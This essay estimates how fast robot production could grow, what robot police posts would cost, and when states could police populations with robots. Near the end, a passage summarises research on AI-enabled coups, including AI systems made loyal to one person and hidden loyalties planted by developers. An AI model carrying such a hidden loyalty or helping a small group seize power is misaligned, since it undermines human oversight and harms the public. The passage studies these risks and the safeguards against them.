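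In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It watches each person's work through phones or other sensors, gives advice as they go, and plans production for whole companies. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers would become about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that office workers who lost their jobs to AI could double the manual workforce. Multiplying these factors and rounding gives about ten times today's physical output.

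That tenfold figure is probably too high, at least in the short run. Manual workers already outnumber office workers worldwide, so moving every office worker into a factory would less than double the manual workforce. Better advice also would not increase the output of a gear-cutting machine that already runs day and night. The most productive firms owe part of their lead to better equipment, which takes time to buy and install. Studies of manual jobs mostly find that the best workers are not many times better than average. If they were, the estimate would be too low.

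In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots and factories. This is still a long way off. At UBTech's Liuzhou plant, which the company promotes as "robots building robots", the humanoids load and unload pallets and carry materials, according to *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* (曹, 2026). Final assembly relies on other equipment, such as robot arms designed to work beside people and rotating worktables.

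Forethought estimates that such robots could double in number about once a year with current physical technology. The main calculation uses American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (Forethought's note misprints these as billions.) If all that output went into more buildings and equipment, matching the original stock would take about two years (5.4 / 2.6). Forethought then assumes that AI makes the same equipment two to four times as productive, which cuts the time to a year or less.

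A slightly fuller calculation allows for wear and for the time it takes to build a factory. The growth rate g then satisfies

g + d = r × e^(−g × L)

where r is the annual output per dollar of equipment, d the share that wears out each year, and L the construction time in years. The last term is there because factories opening today were paid for out of the smaller output of L years ago. The doubling time is ln 2 / g. With r at 0.48 and d at 7 percent, the results are:

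| Productivity of equipment | Factories take 8 months | Factories take 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| As today | 2.2 years | 3.0 years |
| Doubled by AI | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |
| Quadrupled by AI | 0.7 years | 1.2 years |

Annual doubling is therefore possible, but it requires AI to at least double the output of existing equipment, and probably also requires building factories at Chinese speeds. Without that gain from AI, a doubling time of two or three years is a safer estimate. Even this may be optimistic, because mines, power stations and electricity grids would also have to grow, and they generally need more capital than factories for each dollar of annual output.

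The note's second calculation assumes a robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people earning $40,000 a year. It would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to about a year in the main text, mainly because new factories take time and money, but the appendix ends with "a few years". Their assumed price is now too high, since UBTech's full-size humanoids cost about $31,000 to make. However, current robots are far less capable than the calculation assumes, and wages would stop being a good measure of a robot's value once robots were plentiful.

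Quadruped output already doubles faster than this, but that growth draws parts, power and labour from a much larger economy. A robot industry that had to expand its own mines and power supply could not do the same. Forethought replies that resource shortages have never stopped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or mined more. But such adjustments can take years, and some substitutes are new materials. A billion humanoids with 3 kg of magnets each would need 3 million tonnes of magnets, many times what the world now makes in a year.

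Energy also limits growth. A solar panel takes roughly a year to generate as much energy as it took to make, so an industry that ran entirely on new panels could not double much faster than once a year. Better panels or a different source of power would relax that limit.

Falling costs could make growth accelerate. If robots become twice as easy to make, their number can grow twice as fast. Forethought expects that improvement to take one to five doublings, and it would take 4.3 at the 15 percent saving per doubling estimated for Unitree's quadrupeds. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 15 percent less time than the one before, ten doublings would take 5.4 years instead of ten. This assumes that factories and power stations get cheaper as quickly as robots do.

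The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that build things from atoms or molecules. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. From this, Davidson and Hadshar infer that advanced machines might eventually double in days or weeks. Animals are weak evidence for this because they cannot manufacture industrial parts such as gearboxes. Some critics consider the estimate too cautious, since engineers might improve on evolution and very capable AI might develop such machines before building many ordinary robots. In that case, growth would depend on discoveries from early on, whereas the first two stages could multiply today's output many times over with known materials.

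## Does the date of robotic coercion depend on a discovery?

Factories could be making millions of robots a year by the early 2030s with materials already on sale. But a state that wanted to enforce its orders with robots would also need them to operate in streets and buildings largely on their own, at a cost it could afford, and would need people to keep them running.

### Five conditions

| Condition | What would meet it | How a new material could help |
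|---|---|---|
| Software | Robots do the work with few human operators | Hardly at all |
| Bodies and hands | Robots work long shifts outdoors and can manage stairs, doors and objects | Longer-lasting joints, better batteries |
| Number | Factories make enough robots for the posts the state wants to fill | Relief from a shortage, for example of magnets |
| Cost | The state can pay for the robots and their upkeep | Cheaper parts |
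| Maintenance | People or machines repair the robots | Fewer repairs |

All five conditions must hold at once, so the last one to be met sets the date. If the software were ready in 2032 and the other four were met in 2029, halving the price of a robot would not bring the date forward.

McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* applies the same logic to factories. It lists four requirements for large-scale use: safety without fences, long uninterrupted operation, better dexterity and mobility, and much lower cost. McKinsey expects companies that meet only some of them to remain at the trial stage. A government that writes its own safety rules could relax the first requirement, but it would still have to meet the other three.

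The conditions also affect one another. Better software would attract buyers, and their orders would pay for new factories and lower the price. A state can make up for weak software by hiring people to steer the robots, which raises the cost.

### What police forces use now

North American police mostly buy Boston Dynamics' Spot. *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025) reports that more than 60 bomb squads and tactical teams in the United States and Canada were using it by November 2025. About 2,000 Spots were then in use worldwide, mostly by industrial customers. The base price was about $100,000, but the Massachusetts State Police paid around $250,000 for each of its two, including add-ons.

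Seattle's police used a federal grant to buy a Spot robot dog for $360,000 in 2026 and plan to buy another, according to TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026). ABC7's *ICE plans to purchase robot dogs* (2026) reports that in August ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, announced that it wanted to spend up to $2 million on Spots. At the prices Massachusetts and Seattle paid, $2 million would buy five to eight.

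Spot can walk an inspection route by itself, but in police work a person steers it with a tablet and makes the decisions, so it keeps an officer out of danger without replacing one. In Seattle the operator can be nearly a mile away.

Price limits these purchases. Robin Murphy, a robotics researcher quoted by Kelly, doubts that the extra mobility of legs always justifies the expense. But the departments that bought paid up to 225 times the starting price of a Go2. Spot is stronger than a Go2, and with an arm it can open doors. A cheaper robot without those capabilities would not have met these customers' needs.

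Chinese cities have gone further in letting police robots work unattended, though only on traffic duty. Hangzhou put 15 on its streets in May 2026. AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a wheeled machine 1.88 m tall that makes hand signals in time with the traffic lights and tells cyclists to put on a helmet. It works from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., moving between set positions without remote control. If someone ignores three reminders, the system sends a record to a human-run police centre, according to People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026).

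The manufacturer, SUPCON, says nearly 50 of the robots are operating in about eight cities and expects almost 200 by the end of the year. Even 200 is tiny compared with the world's output of robots, so a shortage of robots isn't limiting the number in use.

SUPCON also says its Hangzhou robots have issued more than 170,000 warnings and helped cut helmetless riding and stop-line violations by over 40 percent. Reuters could not verify this, and the warning count looks odd because People's Daily put it at just over 25,000 in late June. The other 145,000 would have come in the next eight weeks, at nearly six times the earlier rate. Perhaps the company changed its software or how it counts warnings.

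Legged humanoids have started similar work. *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (Zhang, 2026) reports that robots built on Deep Robotics' DR02 joined a patrol team at the event on 1 November 2026. The company recommends the DR02 for repetitive roadside advisory tasks and says it can withstand heavy rain and temperatures from −20 to 55°C. If that is true, existing materials are good enough for outdoor work in most climates, though a one-day event cannot show how long the joints last.

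### What one police post would cost

A state needs five officers to fill one post around the clock if each works 1,750 of the year's 8,760 hours. At $40,000 each, Forethought's figure for American manual workers, they cost $200,000 a year. American police generally earn more than $40,000, and police in many poorer countries earn far less.

The robot version needs several assumptions. Each post gets two robots, which covers the time they spend charging and leaves a small reserve.

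Todd assumes that a robot working day and night lasts three years and that its upkeep costs a third of its price each year. Two robots priced at P apiece would then cost a total of 4P/3 a year. Todd also estimates that running the AI cost about $10 an hour in early 2025 and that this falls by two-thirds each year. By early 2027 it would be about $1.10 an hour, or roughly $10,000 a year. Electricity adds less than $300. Remote operators earn the same as officers and also work in shifts, so filling one operator's seat takes five people.

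| Robot, price | One operator per post | One per ten posts | One per hundred posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree R1, $4,400 | $216,000 | $36,000 | $18,000 |
| Average Unitree humanoid in 2025, $24,000 | $242,000 | $62,000 | $44,000 |
| Average UBTech full-size humanoid, $94,000 | $336,000 | $156,000 | $138,000 |
| Seattle's Spot, $360,000 | $690,000 | $510,000 | $492,000 |

If every post needs its own operator, even a free robot saves no money, because the operators cost as much as the officers they replace. Once one operator can supervise ten posts, the yearly bill drops by $180,000, while making the $24,000 robot free would save only another $32,000. The number of robots one person can supervise depends on software, so software affects the cost of a post more than the price of the hardware does.

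Commercial estimates are similar. General Robots, a robotics newsletter, puts the total running cost of a workplace robot at $26,000 a year, of which only $2,000 is for supervision. The table's figure for the $24,000 humanoid with one operator per ten posts is $31,000 per robot.

All of this assumes a robot that can do an officer's whole job at the post, which none can today. A robot that only watches and gives warnings should be compared with a camera and a loudspeaker, which are cheaper still.

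The highest robot price at which the robots cost no more than the officers depends heavily on the wage. The next table gives that price with one operator per ten posts.

| Yearly cost of one officer | Five officers | Highest price if robots last three years | If they last one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $50,000 | $26,000 | $13,000 |
| $40,000 | $200,000 | $127,000 | $64,000 |
| $100,000 | $500,000 | $330,000 | $165,000 |

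UBTech's robots are already cheap enough for a state that pays its officers $40,000 on the three-year assumption, and Unitree's are cheap enough on either assumption. For a state that pays $10,000, Unitree's average humanoid is barely cheap enough, and UBTech's costs more than three times what it would need to. Cost is therefore more likely to be the last condition met in a poor country than in a rich one.

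An article in The Robot Report takes the opposite view, calling unit economics the biggest hurdle for humanoids. One leading developer put the cost of its robot at several hundred thousand dollars, well above what UBTech and Unitree charge. A machine that expensive has to work several shifts a day to pay for itself. The article's other example is more about ability than cost. The best humanoids sort about 1,000 parcels an hour in controlled conditions, while specialised machines sort 1,300 to nearly 3,000.

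A ruler who fears that the police will refuse an order might pay much more for robots than for officers. The highest acceptable price would then depend on the state's budget, and cheaper robots would have even less effect on when robotic coercion begins.

### When there would be enough robots

If quadruped output keeps doubling every ten months from Denain and Rivière's 81,000 in 2025, the number made in the t years after mid-2025 is

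robots made = (81,000 × T / ln 2) × (2^(t/T) − 1)

where T is the doubling time in years, here 0.83. The total reaches one million after 2.9 years, in the middle of 2028, and two million only nine months after that.

| Assumption | One million made by | Two million made by |
|---|---|---|
| 81,000 made in 2025, doubling every 10 months | mid-2028 | March 2029 |
| 58,000 made in 2025, doubling every 10 months | October 2028 | July 2029 |
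| 81,000 made in 2025, doubling every 20 months | November 2029 | April 2031 |

Uncertainty about global quadruped production in 2025 shifts the date by only four or five months, while slower growth would delay it much more. On the main trend, output in mid-2028 would be about 900,000 a year, which is more than today's supply of reducers could support but within reducer makers' expansion plans.

The number of robots a state would want is harder to estimate. A country of 100 million people with three police officers per thousand residents has 300,000 officers, enough to fill 60,000 posts around the clock. At two robots per post, covering those posts would take 120,000 robots. This is only a rough guide to scale, since many officers investigate crimes or work at desks. The robots would cost $2.9 billion at $24,000 each, compared with $12 billion a year for the officers at $40,000 each.

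The world had probably made a total of 120,000 quadrupeds by some point between mid-2025 and mid-2026, but they went to many buyers. A state that could obtain a tenth of world output would not have that many until August 2028, when the world total would reach 1.2 million. Each halving of its share would add about ten months. For a country of 1.4 billion people, the same calculation gives 1.7 million robots. If that country could obtain half of world output, as China perhaps could, it would have them by late 2029.

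Humanoids would take longer because fewer exist. If output reaches 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 and then doubles every nine months, the world will have made 1.2 million of them by about November 2029.

### Price against start date

Combining these estimates shows whether the date depends more on the price of robots or on the arrival of the software. The table is for the country of 100 million people, which pays its officers $10,000 a year, receives a tenth of the world's humanoids and will pay at most $26,000 for each. Cumulative output doubles every nine months from the end of 2026, and prices fall 15 percent with each doubling.

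| Software ready at the start of | Robot costs $94,000 today | $47,000 today | $24,000 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | end of 2032 | late 2029 | late 2029 |
| 2031 | end of 2032 | start of 2031 | start of 2031 |
| 2035 | start of 2035 | start of 2035 | start of 2035 |

Halving the price from $94,000 to $47,000 brings the date forward by three years if the software is ready in 2028, by nearly two if it is ready in 2031, and not at all if it is ready in 2035. Halving the price again doesn't change the date in any row, because by then the last requirement to be met is either the number of robots or the software. With the cheapest robot, delaying the software from 2028 to 2035 pushes the date back by about five years.

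For a state that pays its officers $40,000, the highest acceptable price is $127,000. Every column then matches the cheapest one, so the start date matters rather than the price. A state that waited for the software before buying would take up to four months longer.

A new material that cut the price of a robot by 10% would bring forward only the two dates at the end of 2032, by about six months.

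The table is no more reliable than its dates for the software, which are placeholders. Nobody has a trend for robots' ability to do a police officer's job comparable to the trend for output. The table also leaves out the effect of good software on demand, which would probably speed up production and make the number of robots less of an obstacle in the later rows.

### The case that scale and software are enough

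Unitree told the Shanghai Stock Exchange that AI models and hands are holding back the large-scale use of robots. The company had a reason to stress software, since it was asking investors for money to spend mainly on AI models. But a firm that sells hardware has little to gain by admitting that its products cannot yet do much, and Denain and Rivière agree that most humanoids now on sale do little useful work.

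Robot hands may be less of an obstacle than they seem. Denain and Rivière point out that software has often made up for simple hardware, and cite Physical Intelligence, a company whose robots do high-precision tasks with plain grippers. Dexterous hands also exist already, although the best are expensive. This doesn't prove that current hands would survive years of rough use, but engineers have plenty to try before they need a new material.

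The date might still depend on a discovery, in computer science rather than materials, if robots need a new idea to handle an ordinary street. It is easier to predict if existing methods only need more data and computing power. The traffic robots do not show which is true, because they do a narrow job at intersections that engineers studied beforehand. SUPCON's team and the Hangzhou police collected more than 1,200 hours of traffic data at 28 of them.

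Mass use would also lag behind a working prototype. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first robot with all the relevant human abilities and 100 million or more that are affordable and easy to repair. The participant compares this to Waymo's driverless taxis, where the software basically works but factories and regulatory approval take years. Forethought likewise expects that going from a perfect humanoid to millions of them will take years.

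Those estimates are for replacing human labour in general. The policing example needs only 120,000 robots, about a thousandth of 100 million, so a state could have enough to fill its police posts long before robots had taken over most physical work.

### Where a new material could matter

A discovery would matter most if robots wore out quickly. Todd assumes that a robot can work continuously for three years, but no humanoid has been on sale long enough to confirm this. If robots lasted only six months, the highest price worth paying for one would fall to $36,000 for a state whose officers cost $40,000 each, and to about $7,400 for a state whose officers cost $10,000. The first figure is still above Unitree's 2025 average price. The poorer state might then be able to afford robots only if their joints lasted longer, but that would not necessarily require a new material.

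The state would also need more new robots if each one had a short life. Keeping 120,000 in service would take 40,000 new robots a year if they lasted three years and 120,000 a year if they lasted one. If the state got a tenth of world output, the world would have to make 1.2 million humanoids a year to supply 120,000. If the trend continues, output will reach that level at the end of 2029, about when the state would have assembled its first full fleet, so even a one-year life would hardly delay the state.

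Short running time is a weaker reason for waiting for a discovery, because a state can swap batteries at fixed posts. Kelly reports that Spot runs for about an hour and a half in Massachusetts police work, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a drone, and that the police already find this useful.

Nanotechnology, the last stage of industrial growth, does depend on discoveries. But it has little bearing on when robots could police one country, which could happen once the world has made a million or two ordinary robots. Nanotechnology would matter to a state that wanted several robots for every citizen, or an industrial lead over all its rivals.

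### People the state would still need

With robots, a ruler would need the cooperation of fewer people, but would still need some. In the country of 100 million, staffing one operator's seat for every ten posts would take 30,000 operators. If each robot needed 100 hours of repair work a year, the fleet would also need about 7,000 technicians. Operators and technicians together would number about an eighth of the 300,000 officers. With one seat for every hundred posts, there would be 3,000 operators, fewer than the number of technicians.

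Another objection to the materials question is that the last condition to be met may be political: who controls the robots, and whether the remaining people obey. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is mainly about control. Leaders who want to seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and advanced AI could remove that check. A head of government might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to one person, developers might hide a loyalty to themselves in systems that the state then adopts, or a small group might keep the most capable AI for itself.

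None of those routes requires a better magnet or battery. The proposed safeguards also concern control: rules on how governments may use AI, audits for hidden loyalties, and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers. But the argument assumes AI far more capable than today's, so it supports the view that the date depends on software. It also distinguishes taking over a government, which a small group might do with few robots or none, from policing a whole population daily, which requires a large fleet.

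Some historical evidence suggests that rulers' need for people has limited their power. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews research suggesting that elites extended the vote partly in exchange for service in mass armies. Automated forces would weaken that bargain. But von Knebel ranks automated forces and cheaper repression as contributing factors, behind the automation of work and rising inequality. If workers lost their bargaining power first, democracy could be at risk before any state had a robot police force.

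Some states may also have little need for robots to coerce people. According to Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025), China's ruling party relies on semi-private enforcers to intimidate people and increasingly uses facial recognition and other surveillance software to keep control. A government that can already find and deter its opponents cheaply gains less from robots, so it might not buy many even when it could.

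In democracies, public opposition has delayed purchases without stopping them. New York's police ended their lease of a Spot robot in 2021 after complaints about cost and surveillance, then brought it back two years later. Seattle's council approved its purchase after an assessment of privacy and security risks. New York's two-year delay is as long as a fair amount of progress in production would take, and longer than the time a new material could save in most cases.

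Authoritarian states might meet the other conditions sooner. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether such regimes could expand industry fastest even if others build the most advanced AI. *Regimes and industrialization*, a study of most countries over 200 years, finds that autocracies may have an advantage in industrialising. It argues that their leaders have stronger reasons to favour heavy industry and more tools to push it through. However, the history of steel mills and railways may be a poor guide to robots. Von Knebel also cites evidence that income per person rises by about 20 percent after countries become democratic.

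Location may matter more than the type of regime. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) suggests that even if the United States led in AI, companies would build most robots abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. American AI firms would compete to sell software to those factories, so a country with many factories and weaker AI could buy the software it lacked unless governments blocked the sale. The piece is openly speculative, and export controls on AI chips show that governments sometimes block such sales.

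A state without its own robot industry would depend on foreign suppliers for as long as it used the robots. Each year it would need to replace 40,000 of the 120,000, and it would also need spare parts and software updates. An executive at AiMOGA, a Chinese robot maker, told Reuters that police robots are harder to export than cars because they must work with local police computer systems, be certified and comply with data-protection rules. A government that makes its own rules could meet these requirements quickly, but it could not force a foreign supplier to keep delivering.
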